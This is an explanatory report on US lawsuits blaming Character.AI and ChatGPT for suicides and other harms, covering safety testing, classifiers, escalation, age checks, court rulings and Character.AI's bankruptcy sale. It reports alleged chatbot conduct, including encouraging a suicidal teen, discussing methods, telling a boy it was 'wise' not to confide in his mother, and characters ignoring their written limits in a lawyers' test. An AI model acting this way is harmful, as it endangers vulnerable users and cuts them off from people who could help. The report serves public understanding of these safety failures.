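# What lawsuits over chatbot-linked suicides and other harms reveal about AI companies' safety practice

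## How a chatbot company's safety process works, and how to read a lawsuit

Since October 2024, families, injured users and US states have sued AI chatbot makers over suicides, killings, delusions and other harms that they attribute to conversations with the chatbots. The main defendants are Character.AI, OpenAI and Google. Character.AI runs companion chatbots, which play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are general assistants, which people use for homework and coding but also for advice and company.

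Four areas of safety practice recur in these cases. The first is testing a model before the public can use it. Companies publish some of the results in a system card, a report that comes out around the release date. The second is logging, which means recording conversations and any warnings about them, and deciding who can retrieve those records. The third is escalation, which means alerting someone who can act on a detected danger, such as a human reviewer, a parent, a trusted contact, an emergency service or the police. The fourth is age assurance, which means any method of finding out whether a user is a minor, such as asking, estimating age from behaviour or a face, or checking identity documents.

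### The path of a message through ChatGPT

OpenAI is the example here because most of the suits concern ChatGPT and the company has described its safeguards at some length. OpenAI wrote these descriptions itself, some of them under pressure. The most complete, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), came out in April. That month, families of people killed or injured in a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued the company, as Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*.

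Suppose a 16-year-old gave a false date of birth when signing up for ChatGPT and, a hundred messages into a late-night conversation, tells it that there is no point in going on. Two safeguards should have taken effect by then.

One is testing, which can mean giving a model a single prompt and checking the reply, or running a multi-turn test, which takes the model through a long exchange. The difference matters for this teenager because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) concedes that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might offer a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its own rules. A single-prompt test would count the hotline reply as a pass and miss the later answer.

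By May 2026 OpenAI was reporting internal tests on long conversations. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) says that updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide or self-harm, and by 16% in those about harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates with these figures, so an outsider cannot work out how often the model still responds unsafely.

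The other early safeguard is age assurance. ChatGPT asks for a date of birth, which this user faked. Since January 2026 OpenAI has also run a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, its hours of activity, patterns of use and the user's stated age, and the company applies its under-18 settings when it is unsure. Those settings reduce exposure to content including graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error with a live selfie or a government ID, which an outside firm, Persona, checks. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* acknowledges that the method "is not perfect". It is harder to catch cases where the system mistakes a teenager for an adult, because the teenager has little reason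 to complain.

The message now reaches the model. OpenAI trains its models to follow its *Model Spec* (2025), a published description of how they should behave. OpenAI says it has trained them since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and shift to supportive language, and that it also trains them to direct suicidal users to professional help. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra care for under-18s on self-harm and on requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. This training changes what a model tends to write but does not guarantee how it will respond. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

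Classifiers are automated systems that run alongside the model and score both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies for categories of risk, such as self-harm. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time. A high enough score can block a reply or raise a flag, a record that marks the message or the account as risky. The threshold has to be low enough to catch real crises without sending reviewers too many song lyrics and dark jokes. In August 2025 OpenAI said that some content it should have blocked had got through, usually because the classifier underestimated its severity.

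The company also stores the exchange. Reviewers can then see what came before a flagged message, and a family or a court may later be able to see what the chatbot wrote. But the chatbot does not necessarily take a stored conversation into account next time. To address this, OpenAI introduced safety summaries in May 2026. These are short notes about earlier signs of danger, written by a specially trained model. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separately from ChatGPT's general long-term memory. It reported that in more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some of them presumably contain mistakes.

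A flag protects nobody until a person or a system acts on it. In the process OpenAI described in April 2026, trained staff review the flagged conversation along with the messages around it and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for a deeper investigation, in which staff rate the risk against structured criteria.

Whom the company then alerts depends on the danger and the user. It notifies the police when a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and the April 2026 account mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. Parents who have linked their account to their child's may get an alert about acute distress, but they cannot read the conversations. Since May 2026, adult users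 have also been able to nominate a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), reviewers aim to look at each case within an hour, and the contact receives a brief notice that self-harm came up, without any of the chat. Of these last two alerts, only the parental one is meant for a 16-year-old user, so neither is sent if no parent has linked the accounts.

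Many of these safeguards are recent. Parental controls arrived in autumn 2025, age prediction in January 2026, and trusted contacts and safety summaries in May 2026. Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, died in mid-2025, before any of them existed. Adding a safeguard later shows that a company was able to build one, but US courts often refuse to treat a later fix as proof of earlier fault.

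### The legal claims

The Shamblin suit, summarised in the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), contains the claims that recur in the private cases. Negligence means the company failed to take reasonable care and so caused harm. A design defect means the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous. Failure to warn means the company did not tell users about a danger it knew of or should have known of. Wrongful death is the claim through which relatives or an estate seek damages for a death caused by someone else's wrongdoing.

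These claims concern the safeguards. In the design claim, the Shamblins allege that GPT-4o, the model their son was using, was less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that OpenAI had feasible alternatives, such as ending conversations about self-harm or building a robust route to crisis help. To decide this claim, a court would have to look at testing and escalation. In the negligence claim, they allege that the company accumulated extensive data about their son's suicidal thinking while ChatGPT kept validating it, which raises the question of what was in the logs and whether anybody looked at them.

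OpenAI raises a preliminary objection by describing ChatGPT in its filings as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). This matters because strict product liability, which lets a plaintiff win without proving carelessness, applies to products. The companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from claims over content that other people post. Plaintiffs try to avoid that defense by basing their claims on design features.

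Plaintiffs also have difficulty pointing to a specific defect. In an ordinary design case, an expert can identify the faulty part and propose a better one, but no programmer wrote the line that produced a particular chatbot reply. National Law Review suggests that expert analysis and the exchange of evidence may show which extra safeguards were feasible. That seems right, so the useful argument will probably be less about the wording of any one reply than about classifiers, review queues and age checks, which engineers do design piece by piece.

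State attorneys general rely mainly on consumer-protection law. Their central claim is that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it was not, so their cases focus more on the company's advertising and public promises than on one person's death.

### What each court document can prove

A civil case opens with a complaint, in which the plaintiff's lawyers set out their version of events. Its factual claims are allegations until someone proves them or the defendant admits them. Many complaints in this field quote chat logs. The quotations may well be accurate, but the lawyers chose them from what can be months of conversation. Lawyers use the phrase "on information and belief" for things they suspect but cannot yet document. One Tumbler Ridge complaint uses it for the allegation about who inside OpenAI decided against calling the police, and Bond reports that the company flatly denies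 that account.

The defendant responds in a filing called an answer, where it must admit each allegation, deny it, or state that it knows too little to do either. An admission generally settles the point for that case. A denial tells the reader little, because defence lawyers deny allegations routinely. The company's public statements can be more informative than its admissions or denials. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards weaken in long conversations. This is good evidence that they do, because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

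Before answering a lawsuit, a defendant often files a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to throw the case out. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records, identifies one substantive ruling of this kind, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in May 2025. The judge let most of a mother's claims over her son's death go forward, without deciding whether the app had caused it.

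The next stage is discovery, in which each side must give the other documents and testimony. This is the most valuable part of a lawsuit for understanding safety practice because it can bring out test results, internal messages and records of how reviewers handled flags. An internal email is strong evidence of what its author knew when writing it, but weaker evidence of what the company as a whole believed. Court orders keep much of the material confidential, so the public usually sees it only when a party attaches it to a filing or uses it at trial.

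Many cases never get that far, because the parties settle. The defendant pays or promises something, the plaintiff drops the claim, and no court decides who was right. Garcia and three other sets of plaintiffs ended their suits against Character.AI this way in October 2026. Their cases were dismissed "with prejudice", meaning they cannot bring the same claims again. A company may settle a weak case to save money or a strong one to avoid a public loss, and outsiders can't tell which from the settlement alone.

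A verdict is a finding, usually by a jury, after both sides have presented evidence and questioned each other's witnesses. It is the only one of these outcomes in which jurors weigh the contested evidence and say what they think happened. The plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. The losing side can appeal.

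### The scale of the litigation

The number of suits has grown quickly. In November 2025, *Tracker of tort lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) listed six product-liability suits, five against Character.AI and Google and one against OpenAI. Bond writes that by the start of September 2026 the US broadcaster NPR had found more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users, most of them about ChatGPT. On 2 September, people who were present at the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed 30 more complaints.

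Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also lists four suits that private individuals filed in San Francisco the same day, and a proposed class action over children's data from the day before. New kinds of alleged harm also keep appearing. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*).

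These figures add up to more than seventy suits, excluding the data-collection case. Thirty of those filings come from one shooting, so the total is a poor guide to the number of separate incidents. It also includes cases that have since settled. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 suits are now before a single San Francisco judge in a coordinated proceeding, California's procedure for handling related state cases together. That figure comes from a small local outlet and overlaps with the larger total. California's own suit against OpenAI, which the California Attorney General's Office announced in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is a separate dispute over cybersecurity incidents.

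No court appears to have held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Moen searched federal dockets and attorneys general's websites up to 25 October 2026 and found no such ruling. That search could have missed a decision in a state court, where the coordinated ChatGPT cases are. But on 1 December The San Francisco Focal still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as central to those cases, and news coverage up to early December shows no sign of a trial or verdict in any suit of this kind.

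## Character.AI: the Garcia case and age checks on a companion app

The only substantive ruling Moen found was in a case about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, who died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued on 22 October 2024. The main defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas; and Google.

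### What Garcia alleged

In *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024), Garcia's lawyers, Matthew Bergman, Meetali Jain and colleagues, allege that Sewell started using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14. By early summer he had become withdrawn and quit his school basketball team. The school cited him six times for being late because he could not wake up. He paid for the $9.99 monthly subscription with a card meant for vending-machine snacks. Most of his conversations were with chatbots playing *Game of Thrones* characters, and some were sexual. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters.

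Sewell's parents could see something was wrong. They sometimes took away his phone, and they found him a therapist. The therapist met him five times in late 2023, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and recommended less social media. According to the lawyers, neither the parents nor the therapist knew what he was doing on Character.AI. The lawyers also allege that when Sewell mentioned suicide, the chatbot kept returning to the subject, and that the company neither offered help nor told his parents. If so, the company had conversations that might have helped the adults who were already looking for an explanation.

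In his last exchange, Sewell wrote that he would come home to the character, and the chatbot's reply encouraged him to. The exchange, as the lawyers quote it, doesn't mention suicide. A classifier that scored only those messages would probably have missed the risk, but it would have had a better chance of catching it if it had also scored his earlier messages, which were explicit about suicide.

The lawyers allege that the app had no barrier to minors, such as asking users to confirm that they were 18. Character.AI rated it as suitable for ages 12 and over until about July 2024. The lawyers say that Sewell mentioned his age in some chats and the sexual role play continued. After the rating rose to 17+, children complained in App Store reviews that they had lost access, presumably because of parental controls on their phones. A higher rating from the start could therefore have kept out some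 minors, but only those whose parents had turned the controls on. Sewell once used his mother's computer to set up a new email address so that he could open a new Character.AI account.

The lawyers also ran their own tests for about two hours. They created a character with a written instruction that she would never kiss anyone or be sexual with them, and after a few exchanges the character kissed the tester. They told another character never to tell stories, and it told one at the first request. The test was tiny and the testers had an interest in the result, but it is evidence that a character's written instructions were not a dependable safeguard. The company could have discovered that with a similarly short test. The lawyers also allege, on information and belief, that Character.AI never tested whether its "Therapist" and "Psychologist" characters performed like licensed professionals.

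Chat logs are limited as evidence because users of the app could edit a chatbot's replies. The word "edited" then appeared underneath, as it does in some of Sewell's conversations. His family's lawyers could not tell whether the original replies were more or less harmful than the edited ones, and thought that only the company might still have the originals.

### The claims that survived

All the defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. In her *Order* (2025) of 21 May, Judge Anne Conway, taking Garcia's allegations as true, let the claims for product liability, negligence, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death go forward. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants intentionally inflicted emotional distress on Garcia, partly because the alleged conduct was aimed at Garcia's son and Garcia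 was not there to witness it.

The negligence claim faced a difficulty that will come up in other suicide cases. In Florida, a defendant ordinarily has no duty to stop someone from harming himself unless it has taken custody of him, as a hospital does. Garcia conceded that Character.AI had no physical custody of Sewell. Conway allowed the claim on a different principle, that whoever creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. The claim therefore depended a good deal on what the company knew before it released the app and what testing it had done.

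The defendants also challenged the failure-to-warn claim, pointing out that Garcia had not alleged that she used parental controls or regularly read warnings. Conway found no rule that required her to allege this. At this stage, it was enough that Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers.

Google's involvement goes back to LaMDA, a chatbot model that Shazeer and De Freitas developed there. They wanted to release it in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI the following year. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehired both men. Garcia's lawyers allege, on information and belief, that the founders had left to get around Google's rules. Shazeer gave firmer evidence of their attitude to release when he said in an interview that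 the priority was to "get it to the customers like right, right now" and let people work out what it was good for.

Google replied that it was an investor and cloud services supplier, and had neither made nor distributed the app. Conway agreed that Google would not be liable merely because the app used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed its own technology to the app and provided specialised computing that the app could not have run without. Conway found these allegations enough for a claim that Google supplied a defective component.

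Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing. As evidence of that knowledge, she cited internal Google research into LaMDA's dangers. If she described the research accurately, Google researchers had identified important risks of this kind of chatbot before Character.AI existed. Her lawyers would still have had to prove that the app was built on LaMDA.

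The founders, who live in California, argued that a Florida court had no authority over them. Conway postponed that question so Garcia could gather evidence, and let the founders raise it again after 90 days.

### Why the app counted as a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and Character.AI called itself a service. The legal rule that Florida follows does not define "product" and only gives examples of physical objects, including a car, a water heater and a chair. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words or images as products. In one case that Conway cited, a mother blamed the video game *Mortal Kombat* for her son's stabbing, and the court held that a game's expressive ideas are not a product. Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products.

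Conway dealt with this by separating Garcia's allegations about content from those about design. The sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide were content. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent material. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

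She had a little precedent for this. A Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a pedestrian alleged that its design distracted the driver who hit him. A recommended ruling about the dating app Grindr was closer to Garcia's case, since one of the design choices at issue was not using age-detection tools. The parties ended that case before the court adopted the recommendation.

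The distinction between design and content works well for an age check, which is separate from anything a character writes, but it is less clear for humanlike mannerisms. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) complained of these mannerisms, constant validation and a memory that builds up a psychological picture of a child. Engineers may well have designed for all of these. But a character that writes "Uhm" or flatters the user is producing words, so a defendant can argue that the plaintiff is objecting to content rather than design.

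Conway answered that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Garcia would have had to prove this at trial. For age checks, that would have meant showing that a reasonable check would have kept out her son, who, as she herself said, had opened a new account and looked for other devices when his parents took his phone.

### The free-speech defence

The defendants' main argument would have ended the whole case. *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026) reproduces the core of it from the company's January 2025 motion. The company argued that the First Amendment does not allow damages for harm that comes from protected speech. It said courts had dismissed suits for this reason over several decades, when people blamed songs, films, television programmes and video games for suicides and violence.

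That rule makes sense because almost any sad or violent work will reach somebody in a dangerous state of mind. If a jury could decide afterwards that the work should have been gentler, publishers would avoid dark subjects, and everyone else would lose access to such works.

The First Amendment protects people who want to read or listen as well as those who speak, so it does not help Garcia that a chatbot has no rights of its own. Character.AI has millions of users who want to read its characters' messages, and the court-ordered filters and training limits Garcia was asking for could change the app for adults too. Users also write part of every conversation, much as players do in a role-playing game.

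Character.AI had a strong precedent in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), where the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech and struck down a law restricting the sale of violent games to minors. The involvement of children therefore did not settle the matter. A conversation on Character.AI resembles a novel more than most video games do. It would also be strange if the government could regulate a chatbot's answers about politics as freely as it regulates ordinary products, just because software generated the words. In a news report carried by Middle Tennessee State University, the developers' lawyers warn of a "chilling effect" on the whole AI industry.

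Conway agreed that Character.AI could rely on its users' right to receive speech, because a business can defend its customers' rights. But the company still had to show that what users received was speech. In her view, it had listed other protected media without explaining how its chatbots' output was similar. The Supreme Court protected video games, for example, because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot.

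Conway then considered a question Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised in a 2024 social media case about whether a person makes an expressive choice when a company lets a large language model decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that situation, and concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at this stage.

This leaves the question open. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by one of the groups representing Garcia, goes too far in calling the outputs "not protected speech". *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that the ruling "misses the mark". The free-speech group FIRE calls the analysis "cursory" in its case summary, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. That criticism seems fair, because Barrett's questions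 were about the removal of other people's posts, and Conway did not explain in much detail why they apply to dialogue.

Character.AI could have raised the defence again later with better evidence. But to show that the characters' replies express human choices, it would have needed to explain how its staff shaped them, and the more control it demonstrated, the harder it would have been to deny responsibility for the design.

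No higher court has considered the question in this case. A federal defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit, and Rinkerman records that in July 2025 the court denied the defendants' request for permission to appeal. More lawsuits have been filed since the ruling. On Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* had predicted that the ruling would encourage them, and raised the possibility that it would give plaintiffs false hope.

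Even if the company had won completely on its free-speech argument, the claims about age checks, parental alerts and reporting tools might have survived, because a company can add all of these without changing what its characters write to adults. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, although adults have a right to view much of that material.

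### The other families and Kentucky

Two Texas families sued Character.AI in December 2024. One alleged that when a 17-year-old complained about limits on his screen time, a chatbot described killing his parents as a reasonable response. The other said that their daughter was nine when she began using the app, which was rated 12+.

Families in Colorado and New York also sued in September 2025. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in November 2023, allege that she told a character about her suicidal thoughts and that the app did not direct her to help or alert her parents. Sewell died three months later, and his mother makes much the same allegation about a different character. If both accounts are right, the failure to escalate was probably app-wide that winter.

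The New York family alleged that their daughter attempted suicide after her parents cut off her access. Sewell's parents had also confiscated his phone a few days before he died. These cases are a reason for companies to be careful about how they remove teenagers from companion apps, though two cases can't establish that sudden loss of access is dangerous.

Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), an article on a small news site, other states have cited Kentucky's complaint for a count of more than 21.6 million US accounts, taken from the company's own records. State attorneys general later put the number registered to minors at more than 2.1 million, or about a tenth. That figure presumably leaves out many teenagers who gave a false age. The states also accuse Character.AI of marketing the app as harmless entertainment while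 knowing that it posed serious risks.

### How the safeguards changed

Character.AI announced its first large set of changes on the day Garcia sued, eight months after Sewell died. It said it had recently added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide-prevention line when they typed certain phrases. It also promised a model less likely to show minors sensitive content, a clearer reminder that characters are not real people, and a notice after an hour of use. Such a pop-up helps users who state the danger plainly, but it doesn't alert anyone else.

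In December 2024, days after the Texas suit, the company described a separate model for under-18s and classifiers that filtered users' messages and characters' replies. In March 2025 it introduced weekly emails telling parents how long their teenager had spent on the app and with which characters. The emails left out what the conversations were about, so a parent could learn that a child spent three hours a day with one character and still not know that they had discussed suicide.

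These protections worked only if the company knew which users were minors. For most of this period it relied on the age that users gave, so a teenager who claimed to be an adult got the adult version.

On 29 October 2025, about six weeks after the Colorado and New York suits, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day and lowered the limit over time. They could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

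Character.AI said it would enforce the ban by combining its own age-estimation model with outside tools, including those of Persona, which also handles age checks for ChatGPT. If a user's age was still in doubt, the company could ask for a facial check or an identity document.

The company does not appear to have published error rates for this system. The states' count of 2.1 million accounts can't be used to estimate them, because it covers only minors the company had on record, not those it missed. The system probably misses some minors, because a model that estimates age from behaviour has little data on a new account, and a determined teenager can open another one. The ban also gave teenagers more reason to lie about their age. Before it, a teenager who gave their real age got a more restricted chatbot, and afterwards they got no open-ended chat at all.

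Giella also reports that Character.AI set out further measures in 2026, including better access to mental health resources for users who express thoughts of self-harm and closer monitoring of conversations.

### What the settlement kept from view

On 7 January 2026 the parties in Garcia announced that they had settled, on terms that Rinkerman describes as largely undisclosed. The settlement included Google and the founders, and the families in Texas, Colorado and New York also settled. These were agreements in principle, and the formal dismissals came in October.

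Because of the settlement, no jury heard evidence on the most useful questions about the company's safety practice. The public still does not know what tests Character.AI ran before it offered the app to 12-year-olds, whether any classifier flagged Sewell's or Juliana's messages, or whether any employee read them. Google's internal research might have shown how much the founders knew about the risks when they left Google, and Character.AI's records might have contained the original versions of the edited replies. The families' lawyers may have obtained some of this in discovery.

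### Bankruptcy and the stored chats

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but did not separate the cost of the lawsuits from its other problems. It said it would shut the platform down if no suitable buyer appeared.

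The company asked to sell its assets free of existing claims, according to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on such terms generally does not take on the seller's past liabilities, so anyone with an unresolved claim against Character.AI would mostly have to seek payment from the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors.

The sale also meant that a buyer could acquire years of private conversations. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that the company stores every exchange on its servers. In objecting to the sale, California's attorney general said that each chat is linked to a user's profile and that the data includes risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026).

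Those scores suggest that Character.AI had a way of identifying users it considered risky and recorded the results. It remains unclear when the company began doing so, what the scores measured, and whether a high score led anyone to act.

In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the draft contract Character.AI filed on 5 November contained none of them. The court could still impose protections when it approved a sale.

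On 14 November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, incorporated the day before, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale, arguing in part that the company's privacy policy had promised not to sell personal information.

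Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million in its 2 December announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney will pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court must approve both deals and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI expects to complete the deals around the end of the month.

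Under the announced terms, adults' accounts and chat histories go to the new owner so that users can continue where they left off. Those who object can delete their accounts. Character.AI says it will not transfer under-18 accounts or associated data, a significant concession to the states. The company did not say in the announcement whether it would delete the minors' chats. Deletion would protect their privacy but could destroy evidence that a family or a state might need later.

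The promise also depends on the accuracy of the company's age checks. If a 15-year-old signed up as an adult and Character.AI never noticed, the buyer would receive that teenager's conversations along with everyone else's.

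## Raine v. OpenAI: what happened after messages were flagged

According to California's attorney general, Character.AI kept risk scores for users it had flagged, but outsiders don't know what the company did with those scores. Much more is public about how OpenAI handled flagged ChatGPT messages, mostly through one lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. They allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages in their son's account and that the company never intervened.

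The family's fullest account is the *First Amended Complaint*, which their law firm, Edelson PC, prepared in October 2025. According to the lawyers, Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for chemistry, history and Spanish homework. That autumn he told it that he felt lonely and numb, and in December he wrote that he found it calming to know suicide was possible. By January, they allege, ChatGPT was discussing methods with him, sometimes while also providing crisis resources. In late March and early April he told it about four suicide attempts and said that nobody else knew about them.

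He seems to have wanted someone to know about his plans. The lawyers quote a message from late March in which he considered leaving evidence of them where somebody would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to leave it out. Minutes earlier, it had told him it was "wise" not to confide in his mother. His parents found the conversations only when they searched his devices after his death.

The Raines are seeking damages and a court order requiring age verification and parental controls. Hendrix (2025) reports in *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* that they also made a more unusual request, for OpenAI to delete models built from conversations with Adam and other minors if it obtained those conversations without proper safeguards.

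### What the scores mean

The lawyers allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April 2025. A few hours before his mother found him, Adam uploaded his last image, which showed his preparations and scored 0%.

A classifier's score of 90% indicates high confidence that the text is about self-harm, not a 90% chance that the writer will hurt himself. An essay about suicide in *Hamlet* could easily score higher than a suicidal person's goodbye message that doesn't mention suicide.

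Just over half of the 377 flagged messages (196) scored 50% or less, so the cut-off for a flag must have been lower than that, and not all the flags were clear alarms. The 23 highest-scoring messages are better evidence. If most of them date from December onwards, the account produced more than one such message a week.

The lawyers don't say clearly whether the 377 flagged messages include ChatGPT's replies. They count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, so many of the flagged messages could be replies. A flag on a user's message suggests that the user is in danger, while a flagged reply suggests that the chatbot may be making things worse.

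The numbers are also hard to reconcile with others from the family's side. *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, puts Adam's use in March at 200 chats a day, 11% of them containing self-harm language. If those are daily averages and a "chat" is a message, that makes about 680 messages in March alone, far more than the classifier allegedly flagged in seven months. Either the classifier missed most of them or the lawyers used a looser test for self-harm language, such as a list of keywords.

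### Live monitoring or a later test

The lawyers allege that OpenAI's systems tracked all this "in real-time". Journalists generally took the claim at face value. For example, Arshad (2025) wrote in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* that OpenAI's systems had found the 377 messages.

Somebody probably produced the scores afterwards. They appear in the original complaint, which Hendrix quoted on the day the family filed it. Discovery had not begun, so the family's lawyers would not normally have had OpenAI's internal records. The lawyers attribute the 0% score to the Moderation API, a tool that OpenAI offers to outside developers to score text and images. Anyone with a copy of Adam's chats could have run them through it.

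The lawyers' wording supports the same inference. They write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" textbook warning signs, which suggests that they don't know of any such analysis from the time. OpenAI's own logs would show whether it ran one.

If the messages were scored as Adam sent them, OpenAI had a record of his decline while he was still alive, which would greatly strengthen the claim that it failed to take reasonable care. If the scores came from a later test, they would show only that OpenAI had technology that could detect the danger. That would still help the family's design claim, because it suggests that a safer product was feasible.

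OpenAI did some scoring live. It wrote in its August 2025 post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that classifiers identify replies that go against the model's safety training and that its systems block them automatically, with stronger protections for minors. But those classifiers may not have used the same categories or cut-offs as the public tool, and nobody outside the company knows what scores, if any, they gave Adam's conversations.

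The 0% score would be a serious miss in either case. The lawyers contrast it with OpenAI's claim that the tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. That figure presumably comes from a test set, and it is weak evidence of how well the tool scores a picture whose meaning depends on months of conversation. The image was scored without that context, but the chat model had it, and the lawyers say ChatGPT acknowledged what the picture meant once Adam explained it.

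### What a flag could set off

In its August 2025 post, OpenAI described human review only for users who were planning to harm other people. For users at risk of suicide, it listed measures that all happen inside the app: supportive language, referral to a crisis line, automatic blocking of unsafe replies and, in very long sessions, a suggestion to take a break. By that description, a self-harm flag on Adam's account would probably not have alerted anyone.

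OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. This concern is reasonable, since people may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they think no one else will find out, and some would stop if they expected it to alert the police. A false alarm could also send the police to the home of someone who was writing about suicide for a novel.

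But these arguments are about the police, and they are much weaker as reasons for not having a trained employee read the conversation or for not telling the parents of a 16-year-old.

The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI could at least have stopped the conversations. As evidence, they point out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and once refused to make Adam a picture of a public figure. In both examples, though, ChatGPT declined a single request, and in the second it offered to help with something else. The examples show that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some kinds of request, but not that the company had a working system for ending a conversation or handing it to a person.

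In the same post, published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The family's lawyers treat this as an admission that the company knew of a dangerous flaw and kept selling the product. OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" about the problem but did not say when. If it knew before April 2025, the family's failure-to-warn claim becomes much stronger, so internal test reports from that period will be important. The speed of GPT-4o's testing before release is also in dispute.

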